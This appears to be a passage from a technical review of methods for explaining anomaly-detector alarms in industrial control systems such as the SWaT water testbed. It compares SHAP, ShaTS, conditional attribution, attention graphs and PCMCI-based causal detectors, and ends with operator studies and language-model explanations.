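A list of all 34 variables in the example, which always includes the right one, scored only 2.43. The participants wanted the list to narrow the search but disliked a short list that was often wrong.

On SWaT, residual ranking with the LSTM had roughly the high error rates, and the combined method had roughly the medium ones. These ratings suggest that residual ranking would be slightly useful at best, and that the combined method would be moderately useful if it showed 20 variables. With seven participants, one person choosing one point higher raises the average rating by 0.14, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

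Participants said they would use such a list to decide which tests to run and which written procedures to consult, or combine it with control system logs. They would still have to work out the cause and the remedy themselves. Some also complained that false alarms already send them on "wild goose chases", and a wrong list could make the search for a fault longer.

### Treating each sensor as one player

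More recent methods try to fix weaknesses of SHAP. Ordinary SHAP treats every reading in the window as a separate player, then adds up the contributions of each sensor's readings. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) instead groups all the readings from one sensor or actuator into a single player, which reduces the number of players in a ten-second SWaT window from 690 to 44. It then estimates each Shapley value from 880 sets of players.

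The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. According to the paper's results table, ShaTS ranked a manipulated component first for 13 of those 21, though the paper's text gives 14. Ordinary SHAP did so for five, according to the same table. ShaTS ranked a manipulated component among the top three for 15.

This is a clear improvement over SHAP, but Franco de la Peña and colleagues used a supervised detector, trained on labelled attacks. They also split the recording into short segments, so the training and test data could contain different parts of the same attack. A detector trained only on normal data has no examples of attacks from which to learn which variables matter.

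Even a component with by far the largest contribution can be healthy. In attack 30, the attackers kept pump P-101 running and falsified a tank level, among other changes. Koistinen and colleagues record that the backup pump P-102 then started by itself because the level in another tank had fallen. ShaTS attributed 91.6% of the contribution to P-102 and only 2.8% to P-101. The backup pump was behaving unusually, like the flow sensor in the tank example, but replacing it would have achieved nothing.

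### Comparing with similar normal moments

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, concentrate on the baseline. For each variable *j*, their method works as follows:

1. Leave out variable *j* and search the normal recording for the three windows that best match the remaining variables.
2. Replace the readings of *j* in the suspect window with those from each of the three matches.
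3. Run the detector again and average the fall in the score.

In symbols, with *W* as the suspect window and *K* matches,

*φ*ⱼ = (1/*K*) Σ [ *f*(*W*) − *f*(*W* with *j* replaced) ]

To make the search faster and less sensitive to noise, they compare short codes for the windows instead of the raw readings. One version gets the codes from a variational autoencoder, and the other from UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar windows close together.

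Both versions were tested on SWaT with detectors trained only on normal data. The table shows recall, which here means the average share of an attack's manipulated variables that rank near the top.

| Method | In the top three | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ShaTS | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Conditional, UMAP codes | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Conditional, autoencoder codes | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

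Picking three of SWaT's 51 variables at random would give a recall of 0.06, so SHAP was no better than chance here. ShaTS did much better than SHAP even without attack labels, which supports grouping the readings by sensor. The autoencoder version did better still, and it also beat ShaTS with four other types of detector, with a top-three recall between 0.43 and 0.56.

It is less certain that the conditional baseline explains the improvement, because the method also differs from ShaTS in replacing one variable at a time instead of averaging over many sets. Mishra and colleagues compare random and matched baselines directly, but they illustrate the difference with one example and give no overall figures. Matching also becomes difficult once an attack has spread, because the remaining variables are abnormal too and the closest normal windows may come from a quite different situation.

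Their method took about 22 seconds to explain one window on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for an occasional alarm but too slow for every reading. ShaTS took about as long in the same test, although it took less than one second in most of the trials by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, which used much shorter windows.

Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on an industrial blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it picked out the right groups of sensors in nearly all the cases they examined. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the SWaT results because the paper doesn't give the number of cases and one of its authors works for the company that supplied the data.

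### Links drawn from attention

A ranked list doesn't show how a fault spread from one component to another. Koistinen and colleagues try to show this with a graph network that uses attention. After an alarm, their program displays the three variables with the largest errors and draws arrows for the strongest attention weights to and from them.

In 15 of the 20 SWaT attacks that raised an alarm, the displayed variables included a manipulated component. These variables are chosen by their prediction errors, which is ordinary residual ranking. Each new alarm added three more variables, so long attacks gave the method several chances to include a manipulated component. In 12 of the 20 attacks, the arrows agreed at least partly with known relations in the plant.

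That second figure depends on generous judgements. An arrow between the right components counted as partly correct even if it pointed the wrong way. The researchers made the judgements themselves by comparing the arrows with plant documents and earlier studies, and they say they are not experts in the system.

Attention weights show which variables the network used in its predictions, but two variables can help predict each other without either affecting the other. This network's arrows often connected pumps or valves that behave alike but are far apart in the plant. Giving the network a rough plan of the plant removed many of these arrows. The plan may also remove some real connections between distant stages, such as the one in an attack on DPIT-301, a pressure sensor in the filtering stage. The false pressure readings kept restarting the backwash, and when the alarm came, 14 minutes after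 the attack began, the flow meter in the last stage had the largest error.

Detectors that learn explicit causal graphs or rules take a different approach, in which the alarm itself identifies a broken relation.

### The same attacks under three methods

The table shows, for each of ten SWaT attacks, whether a manipulated component was among the top three variables. The attention network needed only to place the component in the top three for one alarm during or close to the attack. The conditional method is the version that uses autoencoder codes.

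| Attack | What the attackers manipulated | ShaTS | Conditional | Attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve MV-101 | No | Yes | No alarm |
| 2 | Pump P-102 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Valve MV-504 | No | No | No alarm |
| 7 | Level sensor LIT-301 | Yes | Yes | No alarm |
| 8 | Pressure sensor DPIT-301 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Flow sensor FIT-401 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | Valve MV-303 | No | No | Yes |
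| 19 | Chemical sensor AIT-504 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 26 | Pump P-101 and level sensor LIT-301 | No | No | No |
| 30 | Pump P-101, valve MV-201 and level sensor LIT-101 | Yes | No | Yes |

In attack 19, the attacked sensor's own residual was too small to raise the alarm. ShaTS, applied to a detector trained on labelled attacks, attributed 92% of the contribution to that sensor. The conditional method left the sensor out of the top three in attack 19 but attributed 93% to it in attack 20, which targeted the same sensor.

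The conditional method's top three contained no manipulated component for 14 of the 36 attacks that affected the plant (attacks 3, 4, 13, 14, 17, 19, 23, 24, 26, 29, 30, 35, 36 and 37). At least nine of these involved a pump or a valve, which fits the weak results that Fung and colleagues reported for on/off actuators. ShaTS failed in the same way on six of the 21 attacks that its detector caught (attacks 1, 4, 17, 22, 26 and 37).

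The version with UMAP codes also failed on 14 attacks. It succeeded on four where the autoencoder version had failed (23, 24, 26 and 30) and failed on four where the autoencoder version had succeeded (1, 16, 28 and 33). The two versions differed only in how the program searched for similar windows, but that changed the result for eight of the 36 attacks. An operator cannot know in advance which version will be right about the next attack.

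Finding the right part of the plant is easier than finding the component. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues grouped the variables by SWaT's six treatment stages, ShaTS ranked an attacked stage first in 19 of the 21 detected attacks. Those 19 include attack 17, where it had attributed the alarm to the wrong valve, and attack 30, where it had attributed it to the backup pump. With only six stages, a correct result by chance is much more likely, and the detector was again trained on labelled attacks. But a technician who knows which stage to inspect has far fewer devices to check, and can compare their readings with what the water is doing.

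## Detectors built so that an alarm names a broken relation

A detector can also check relations between variables separately and report which relation no longer holds. In the earlier tank example, an attacker subtracted 35 mm from the level signal, and ranking the variables by residual attributed most of the anomaly to a healthy flow sensor. The table shows the same moment for a detector that checks three relations instead.

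| Relation in normal running | What the readings show | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The level changes by inflow minus outflow | The level drops 40 mm in ten seconds instead of 5 mm | No |
| The valve opens when the reported level falls to 500 mm | Reported level 500 mm, valve open | Yes |
| Water flows in at 40 litres a minute when the valve is open | Valve open, flow 40 litres a minute | Yes |

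Only the water balance fails. The flow sensor agrees with the valve, so the fault is probably in the level sensor, unless the tank has suddenly lost water.

This evidence lasts for a single reading. Afterwards the false level rises and falls in step with the true one, and all three relations hold again. A detector could compare the level with the total inflow and outflow since a known starting point, but small errors would add up. If the outflow estimate is 1% too low, the calculated level drifts by 0.05 mm per reading and is 35 mm off after about two hours.

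### How a program looks for causes in recordings

Engineers can write such relations by hand, or a program can search for them in recordings of normal operation, as Meli's proposed detector does. A search based on correlation alone would find too many relations, because it would include indirect ones. If opening a valve increases the flow, and the flow raises the level, the valve's position also correlates with the level's later rise, even though the valve affects the level only through the flow.

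The search therefore relies on conditional independence. Two variables *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given *Z* if, for anyone who already knows *Z*, *X* adds no information about *Y*. Conditional mutual information measures how much it adds:

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = E[ log ( *p*(*x*, *y* | *z*) / ( *p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*y* | *z*) ) ) ]

This is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. Meli assumes linear relations with normally distributed errors, which reduces the test to a partial correlation. With one conditioning variable, that is

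*ρ*(*XY* | *Z*) = ( *ρ*(*XY*) − *ρ*(*XZ*) *ρ*(*YZ*) ) / √( (1 − *ρ*(*XZ*)²) (1 − *ρ*(*YZ*)²) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between the valve and the flow, 0.8 between the flow and the rise in level, and 0.72 between the valve and the rise in level. The numerator of the partial correlation between the valve and the rise in level, given the flow, is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the program drops the direct link from valve to level and keeps the two links through the flow.

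Jakob Runge and colleagues introduced the algorithm that Meli uses, PCMCI, in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017). It works in two stages:

1. The PC stage (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) starts with every variable at every past delay, up to a chosen maximum, as a possible cause of a given variable. It tests each candidate while holding constant no others, then the strongest other candidate, then the two strongest, and so on. It drops a candidate once no dependence remains.
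2. The momentary conditional independence (MCI) stage tests each surviving candidate again, this time holding constant the other surviving causes of the variable and the candidate's own causes.

The MCI stage reduces false links between variables that change slowly. A tank's level is always close to its level a moment earlier, so two unrelated tanks that both fill for an hour can look related. Holding each tank's own past constant removes most of this false resemblance. Meli's paper states both removal rules backwards, so that they remove a candidate when it does show dependence. This is presumably a misprint, because Meli ran the standard public software.

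### From live coefficients to an alarm

Before the search, Meli thins the recordings to a step based on their main frequencies, which is about three minutes for SWaT, and removes nearly constant variables. After the search, only links with above-average coefficients remain. The nominal model predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its causes at delay *τ*:

*x*ⱼ(*t*) = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ(*τ*) *x*ᵢ(*t* − *τ*)

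During operation, the program estimates the same coefficients again by least squares from the incoming readings. A link counts as broken when

| *c*(live) − *c*(normal) | > *ē*

and a single broken link is enough to raise an alarm. Each link has its own threshold,

*ē* = √ Σₜ ( *c*(normal) − *ĉ*(*t*) )²

where *ĉ*(*t*) is the coefficient estimated from the normal recording up to time *t*.

This formula adds up the squared errors without dividing by their number, so a longer normal recording can only raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive. Meli learned the SWaT coefficients from 70% of the normal recording, or about 1,930 three-minute steps. Real errors vary from step to step, but if every error were 0.02, the threshold would be 0.02 × √1,930 = 0.88, and a link with a normal coefficient of 0.8 could disappear without an alarm.

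The live estimate also needs several steps of data. A 21-minute attack provides seven steps. A correlation of 0.5 estimated from seven independent points has a standard error of about 0.28. Another weakness is that a constant offset in a sensor doesn't change its correlations once the offset is in place.

### Results on SWaT and Pepper

Meli compared the detector with a recurrent network (RNN), a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a convolutional autoencoder (TCE). All figures are percentages.

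| Measure | Causal links | RNN | TCN | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, precision | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| SWaT, recall | 100 | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| SWaT, F1 | 100 | 76 | 74 | 73 |
| Pepper, precision | 66 | 84 | 89 | 86 |
| Pepper, recall | 92 | 79 | 73 | 95 |
| Pepper, F1 | 77 | 82 | 80 | 90 |

The causal detector was perfect on SWaT but had the lowest F1 on Pepper, where a third of its alarms were false. The number of links may be one reason. The causal model for Pepper includes 243 variables, compared with 33 for SWaT. If each link has a 0.1% chance of wrongly appearing broken at a given step, independently of the others, then 100 links give a false alarm at 9.5% of steps and 1,000 links at 63%.

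The perfect score is based on nine attacks. A detector that catches only 72% of attacks in the long run would catch all nine about one time in twenty. Meli says the selection covers attacks longer than the three-minute step, but that doesn't explain why there are so few. Attack 35, for example, lasted eight minutes and isn't on the list. Meli also tuned the threshold for the best accuracy, which requires labelled attacks.

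Meli's causal model took about 25 seconds to learn for SWaT and 320 seconds for Pepper, while training a network took an average of 220 and 500 seconds, respectively. Once learned, the causal model takes about a millisecond for each live check. Some of the time saved on SWaT probably comes from keeping only one reading in 180, and the paper doesn't say whether the networks trained on the thinned data too. Causal discovery can take longer. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 minutes for SWaT with a related algorithm, and *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) reports more than 70 minutes with PCMCI.

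None of this shows that the causal detector needs less data, because Meli never varied the amount. Thinning the data reduces the number of readings, but they still cover the same number of days. Networks may not need all of the data either. According to Homaei and colleagues, a 2023 comparison of five neural detectors on SWaT and another industrial dataset found that about 40% of the training data gave nearly the best results.

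### What the explanations named

To explain an alarm, Meli ranks each variable by how much its links to its effects have changed. The table shows the cases the paper describes in most detail.

| Anomaly | What the attacker manipulated | What the explanation named |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, attack 8 | Pressure sensor DPIT-301 | Flow sensor FIT-401 |
| SWaT, attack 26 | Pump P-101 and level sensor LIT-301 | Links between FIT-401 and pump P-301, and between P-101 and sensors in later stages, including FIT-401 |
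| SWaT, attack 27 | Level sensor LIT-401 | FIT-401 |
| Pepper, lights | Lights | Pressure sensors on the touchpad |
| Pepper, joints | Joints | Knee temperature, with joint variables making up 11 of the top 24 |
| Pepper, wheels | Wheels | Stiffness and temperature of the attacked wheels |

The wheel attack is the clearest success. In the light attack, the explanation pointed to the touchpad, which nobody had tampered with. Meli suggests this happened because programmers normally switch Pepper's lights off while someone uses its tablet, so lights that come on at random disturb the usual relation between the lights and the touchpad. Someone who knew this convention might trace the alarm to the lights, but a technician who inspected the touchpad would find nothing wrong.

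On SWaT, Meli reports that variables from the affected stages always appeared among the top three of 33. This test is lenient. If an attack affects one stage with six of the 33 variables, three variables picked at random include one from that stage 46% of the time, and with two such stages the figure is 76%. Still, random picks would succeed nine times out of nine with a probability of only 0.1% to 8%, so the ranking does contain some information about the stage.

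The ranking is less informative about which component was attacked. The sensor FIT-401 appears in the explanations of attacks 8, 26 and 27, and Meli says attack 30 looked the same as attack 26, but the attackers didn't manipulate that sensor in any of the four. The ranking also adds up changes over the whole attack, so it is more useful in a later investigation than at the moment of the alarm.

### Hidden causes and changing relations

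PCMCI's links are causal only under assumptions that plants often violate. One is that the recordings include every common cause of the variables. Homaei and colleagues give the operating mode as an example of an unrecorded common cause. A switch from filtering to backwash changes both flow and pressure, so the two can move together even if neither affects the other. A detector that has learned a link between them might raise an alarm during a long period without backwash, even though every component is working.

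The relations also have to stay the same over time. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) adapts PCMCI to systems whose relations change from one regime to another. This version suits a plant with several modes better, but it has to learn each mode's relations from only part of the recording.

Meli used the original PCMCI, which also assumes that effects arrive at least one time step after their causes and tests only links with a delay. In a water plant, the flow responds to a valve within seconds, so at three-minute steps both changes usually fall into the same step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends the algorithm to links within a single time step. This version, PCMCI+, is meant partly for data too coarse to show the delays.

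Meli found linear relations sufficient for the two datasets. A linear relation only roughly describes an on/off controller, which does nothing until the level reaches a limit and then opens the valve fully. Meli notes that PCMCI also works with non-linear tests, but the quick live calculation requires linear relations.

### Why feedback control hides causes

Causal discovery also depends on faithfulness, the assumption that a cause and its effect show some statistical dependence. Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that feedback control breaks this assumption, because a controller is meant to stop disturbances from affecting the variable it controls.

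Consider a heated vessel. A disturbance *D*, such as colder feed, pushes the temperature *P* away from its target *R*, and the controller adjusts the heater output *O* until the gap closes. In Kennaway's simplest model,

d*O*/d*t* = *k* ( *R* − *P* ), *P* = *O* + *D*

Kennaway simulated this for 1,000 seconds with a fixed target and a randomly varying disturbance.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
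|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heater output and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and heater output | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these runs, so the data show no sign of the real links. They do show a nearly perfect correlation between two variables that affect each other only through the temperature. More data of the same kind would not help, because the near-zero correlations result from the controller working well.

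A detector trained on such data would monitor the relation between the feed and the heater. If the temperature sensor stuck, the controller would act on a false reading and the heater would stop compensating for the feed. The detector would then flag the feed and the heater, although both are healthy.

Causes are easier to see in some other control loops. A tank that refills whenever its level gets low still has a visible cycle, and SWaT's tanks behave this way. This may help explain why Meli's graph broadly follows the plant's layout. Most links in the graph run from one stage to the next, and variables in the last stage drive several in the third, where the backwash water goes.

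*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) tested eight methods for finding which recorded variables directly affect a target such as product quality, using 1,190 simulated plants with known causes. PCMCI+ ranked a true cause first in 78% of the plants, compared with 13% for guessing. When several difficulties occurred together, such as a faint signal, strong hidden causes and causes that act only jointly, that share fell to 41%, and the method selected no variables in 31% of plants.

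In an otherwise moderate setting, the share of true causes among the variables PCMCI+ selected fell from 79% to 47% when slowly drifting sensor error made up half of each reading's variation. Causal methods also need enough recordings. PCMCI+ picked the wrong variable first more often with 25 production batches than with 200.

Switching on a simulated controller made little difference to PCMCI+, but this doesn't answer Kennaway. Ziletti removed the disturbance from the candidate causes whenever the controller was on, because the controller may leave no trace of the disturbance's effect in the data. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can find the cause that the controller hides. The hidden common causes were also fairly mild, since each affected the target only through a recorded variable.

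Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran about 30 million trials of ten causal discovery methods under 33 kinds of violated assumption in *TCD-Arena*. The methods tolerated different violations, and combining several methods could make the results more robust.

### Which end of a broken link has failed

A blocked pipe, an incorrect flow sensor reading, or a valve that is not in its reported position can each break the same relation between the valve and the flow behind it.

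Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues (2026), in *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data*, work out when the direction of a link between two variables can identify the root cause. They compare a normal period with one already known to be abnormal and look for coefficients that differ. If the coefficient from *X* to *Y* has changed, they count *Y* as the root cause, because the way *Y* responds has changed. When *X* acts on *Y* after a delay, the time order gives the direction. When both change within the same time step, the direction may remain unknown, in which case they can conclude only that at least one of the two is a root cause.

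Even when the direction of a relation is known, a false sensor reading can make the rule locate the fault in the wrong variable. The rule treats recorded values as the real ones, so if the valve's reported position is false, it still attributes the fault to the flow.

Ruer and colleagues tested their methods on eight time series from a computer system that processes messages, with 1,000 normal and 100 abnormal observations. Experts had identified two root causes. One had no recorded cause, so a changed coefficient was unlikely to reveal it. The new methods found the other, along with three false positives. A simpler approach, which learns one graph for each period and compares the two, flagged all eight series as root causes. Meli's detector partly avoids this problem by keeping the links from the normal graph and re-estimating only their coefficients.

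Koistinen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their attention network. In attack 35 on SWaT, the attackers switched off pump P-101 and kept its backup off. The network's graph showed a strong link between a valve in the third stage and a flow sensor in the sixth, but no clear causal direction, and neither component had been attacked. The alarm came four seconds after the attack began. A stopped pump in the first stage could hardly disturb the sixth that quickly, so the alarm may have been a coincidence.

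The pattern of broken links can help narrow down the cause of an alarm. In simulations of a power grid, *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (2026) finds that an error in one sensor changes mainly that variable's links, while a cyberattack changes links across the grid. If every broken link involves the same sensor, that sensor is probably at fault. The pattern is less useful when a controller acts on the false reading, because the disturbance then spreads to healthy components.

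### Relations taken from the plant's design

Engineers already know many of a plant's relations, so the program doesn't have to discover them. For a tank with floor area *A*, the water balance is

*A* × change in level = ( inflow − outflow ) × time

The area is the only unknown. If 40 litres flow in during one minute with the outlet shut and the level rises 20 mm, the area is 2 square metres. One filling is enough to fit the model, whereas a neural network needs many examples of filling and emptying. If sensors measure all the flows, the balance also holds in every operating mode, even those missing from the recordings. It also shows the direction of cause and effect, which correlations between variables in the same time step can't.

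An engineer has to spend time writing the equations, which is much harder for fouled filters or chemical reactions than for a tank. A compromise is to build known relations into a neural network. Homaei and colleagues tested a physics-based network by Raman and Mathur alongside ordinary ones on SWaT. The physics-based network reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a convolutional network, 0.86 for an LSTM autoencoder and 0.91 for a more elaborate network called InterFusion.

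A program can also learn invariants, conditions that have always held in normal operation, such as "these two pumps never run together". An alarm is easy to understand when it shows which invariant was broken. But a condition may have held only because the recording was short. A rule that held on 30 independent occasions could still fail on nearly 10% of future ones, since a rule with a 9.5% failure rate has about a 5% chance of holding 30 times in a row (0.905³⁰). Learned rules therefore need recordings that include rare routines as much as neural networks do. On SWaT, many of the pump and valve combinations in the attack recording never occur in the normal one, so rules based on the normal combinations would raise many alarms, including some not caused by attacks.

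In *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed*, Koutroulis, Mutlu and Kern (2022) use a small amount of expert knowledge to select the important dependencies and train a detector on them. Homaei and colleagues say the study reported no false alarms on SWaT, but when they tried the approach themselves, its precision was 0.93, so some alarms were false.

Another option is to use the plant's layout to decide which variables a network may connect. With 51 variables there are 2,550 possible directed pairs, but only 204 would remain if each variable depended directly on just four others. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, trains a network only on existing physical connections. According to the project summary, which gives no figures, this design takes fewer parameters, detects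 anomalies about as well as leading methods, and makes alarms easier to attribute and the detector harder to evade.

*Data-Driven Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Steude, 2025) describes a method that requires even less from the engineer, who specifies only which signals belong to which subsystem and which subsystems affect which others. A neural network flags the abnormal subsystems, and a search through the graph of these effects then looks for the ones that could have caused the rest. The life-support system of the Columbus module on the International Space Station motivated the work because it produces thousands of signals, too many for anyone to relate one by one. The method identifies a subsystem, and the technician must still find the faulty component within it.

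### Other causal detectors on SWaT

Several other studies have tested causal detectors on SWaT. *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives results for five of them and for an ordinary deep network. Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable because the studies selected attacks and set thresholds differently.

| Study | Causal detector | F1 | F1 of ordinary networks in the same study |
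|---|---|---|---|
| Meli | PCMCI links, nine attacks | 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Homaei and colleagues | Learned links with expert constraints | 0.94 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Khosravinia and colleagues | PCMCI links inside an attention network | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* | Five detectors | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.79 |

Most of the causal detectors did slightly better than the ordinary networks they were compared with, but none except Meli's came close to a perfect score. Meli's result is therefore probably due in good part to the choice of attacks and the tuned threshold.

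Khosravinia and colleagues also tested how much their detector depends on having the right links. PCMCI had kept 533 of 18,207 possible links between SWaT's variables at different delays, and the network predicted each variable mainly from its supposed causes. Removing a random quarter of the links lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.80, removing half lowered it to 0.77, and allowing every possible link lowered it to 0.66. A sparse graph helped this network, but these results don't prove that the links are causal, and the researchers treat the graph only as a useful guide.

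They tested explanations only on recordings from computer servers, because their SWaT data has no labels for individual variables. Their best method replaced one variable's history at a time with its normal median and ranked the variables by how far the anomaly score fell. For an anomaly with *n* affected variables, the top *n* in this ranking included 57% to 60% of them on average, compared with 50% to 54% for the best of the ordinary detectors. This method is a form of attribution, so even here the explanation is a ranking of variables, not a broken link.

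Homaei and colleagues report that, on their industrial datasets, their method's explanations ranked the right cause first in 78% of cases, against 49% for integrated gradients and 45% for SHAP. They also say that 91% of the links they could check on SWaT obey known physical relations, but a high figure was to be expected because their program had already used such relations to correct the graph.

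Their main example is also doubtful. They describe attack 1 on SWaT as a manipulation of level sensor LIT-101 and say their method identified that sensor, and they treat valve MV-101 as a component affected later. But in the attack list that other researchers use, attack 1 targeted MV-101.

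## What operators and authorities ask of an alarm

Researchers mostly judge explanations by comparing them with a list of known attacks. Operators in a working plant have no such list when an alarm goes off. They have to decide whether to believe the alarm, where to look, and whether to stop anything while they investigate.

### How plants handle alarms now

AI detectors catch attacks in research studies, but few plants use them. To find out why, Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 people who work on protecting industrial control systems (*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees and divides their work with alarms into three phases.

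| Phase | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | Set up the detection system | Detect anomalies |
| During an incident | Diagnose alarms and respond to them | Help with the diagnosis |
| Afterwards | Manage and improve the alarm system | Suggest better alarm rules |

Most research on neural detectors addresses the task in the first row. The practitioners often had more trouble with the other two, especially diagnosis, and Fung and colleagues propose building AI tools for those tasks.

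The interviews also revealed barriers that a more accurate detector wouldn't remove. Many plants collect limited data, and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and a lack of technical capability. A plant that doesn't store its readings can't train any detector, even one that needs only eight hours of data, and its engineers can't check an alarm against past readings.

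The researchers recommend building trust through interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model works. A plant could, for instance, run the detector beside its existing alarms for a few months without connecting its output to anything.

Eighteen interviews are enough to find most of the common problems. If one practitioner in ten had a particular problem, a random sample of 18 would have an 85% chance of including at least one who had it. A sample this small can't measure how common each problem is.

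### A dashboard for power plant operators

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (XAI means explainable AI) describes an attempt by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues to help operators diagnose anomalies. They worked with LEAG, a German energy company, on a 900-megawatt unit of its coal-fired plant at Boxberg. Four or five operators run the unit from a control room, in shifts that are quiet until something goes wrong. LEAG supplied ten years of stored readings and alarms, totaling more than three terabytes. An autoencoder trained on normal operation detects the anomalies, and a dashboard explains them in five ways.

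| Explanation | How the program produces it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past anomalies | Groups anomalies whose errors are spread over the signals in a similar way | Finding a cause that someone has already identified, such as a clogged coal mill |
| Contribution of each signal | Adds up each signal's reconstruction error and shows the shares in a ring chart | Deciding where to send a field operator |
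| Actual and expected trend | Plots a signal beside the autoencoder's reconstruction of it | Seeing how the signal departs from normal |
| Related alarms | Lists the control system's own alarms from the same period | Adding context |
| Text summary | Fills in a fixed template, calling a score "very high" above a set level | Reading the main findings quickly |

The "expected" trend can be misleading because an autoencoder can partly reproduce a fault. The expected line then moves towards the faulty measurements, which makes the problem look smaller than it is.

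In September 2023 the developers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at LEAG's training centre and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant for decades. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

All five rated the ring chart of contributions highest among the explanations. Most also rated the comparison of actual and expected trends "absolutely helpful", because their current screens don't show a signal's normal limits beside its readings. The list of related alarms was rated higher than the researchers had expected. Operators can already see every alarm elsewhere, but have to search for the relevant ones by hand. Nobody rated the text summary, which the developers added after the workshop at the operators' suggestion.

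One of the operators wanted an adjustable alarm threshold, so that nobody would have to watch the dashboard constantly. Others wanted plain names in place of the coded sensor labels, which a new field operator may not be able to read. All the operators agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

Their main worry was the button for rejecting an anomaly as false, because a colleague who always clicked "object" could teach the system to hide real faults. *DAICS* has the same danger, since a technician's mistaken dismissal becomes training data.

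### Approval and performance

These ratings measure approval. Nobody at LEAG had to diagnose a fault both with and without the dashboard, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone diagnose faults faster or more accurately. The dashboard also ran on exported recordings instead of live plant data. Two of the paper's authors work for LEAG, the operators' employer, and the interviewers were presenting their own product, so politeness may have raised the scores.

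The ring chart was popular, but an operator can find it helpful and still send a colleague to the wrong machine. The chart ranks signals by residual, and in the tests on attacks described earlier, the largest residual belonged to the wrong variable about three times in five, even with the best network. Worn or clogged equipment may be easier to trace than an attack, but Dix and colleagues don't report how often the chart was right.

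In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of 92 people, most of them chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups of 23.

| Group | Less important alarms filtered out | Procedures | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
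| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three failures. In the easiest, an automatic pressure control stopped working and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, there was a cooling system fault and a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating. The simulator logged reaction times, the accuracy of the adjustments, and the outcome, which ranged from safe operation to an implosion or an overheated reactor.

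The AI support helped with the easy and moderate failures, but in the hardest one, the group with filtered alarms and paper procedures did best. More help on the screen may be a burden when many alarms are already coming in. But each group had only 23 people, and with about half of them succeeding, the difference between two groups' success rates has a margin of error of roughly 29 percentage points.

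This experiment tested advice on what to do, not explanations of a neural detector's alarms. The 2024 survey of seven operators measured only how useful they thought a ranked list would be. So none of these studies shows that explaining a detector's alarms leads to faster or more correct diagnosis.

A direct test would give operators the same alarms with and without explanations, and would include some wrong explanations to see how often operators follow them. It would have to be much larger than the LEAG study. Suppose operators find the right component 50% of the time without explanations and 70% of the time with them. If each operator diagnoses one alarm, the study needs about 93 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Giving each operator several alarms would reduce that number.

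### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a detector's numbers into sentences. One example is AXIS, a project that Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, describes, in which a language model looks up relevant information before writing about an alarm. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, go further and give the language model rules that their program has learned from normal recordings. Their system, SCDT, works as follows:

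1. The program cuts the normal recording into windows of 30 readings and notes the settings of all the pumps and valves at the start of each window.
2. For each sensor, it computes 13 statistics per window, including the highest and lowest values, the slope in each third of the window, and the amount of fluctuation.
3. It groups similar windows that share the same pump and valve settings. For each group it stores the range of every statistic, leaving out the most extreme 0.5% at each end.
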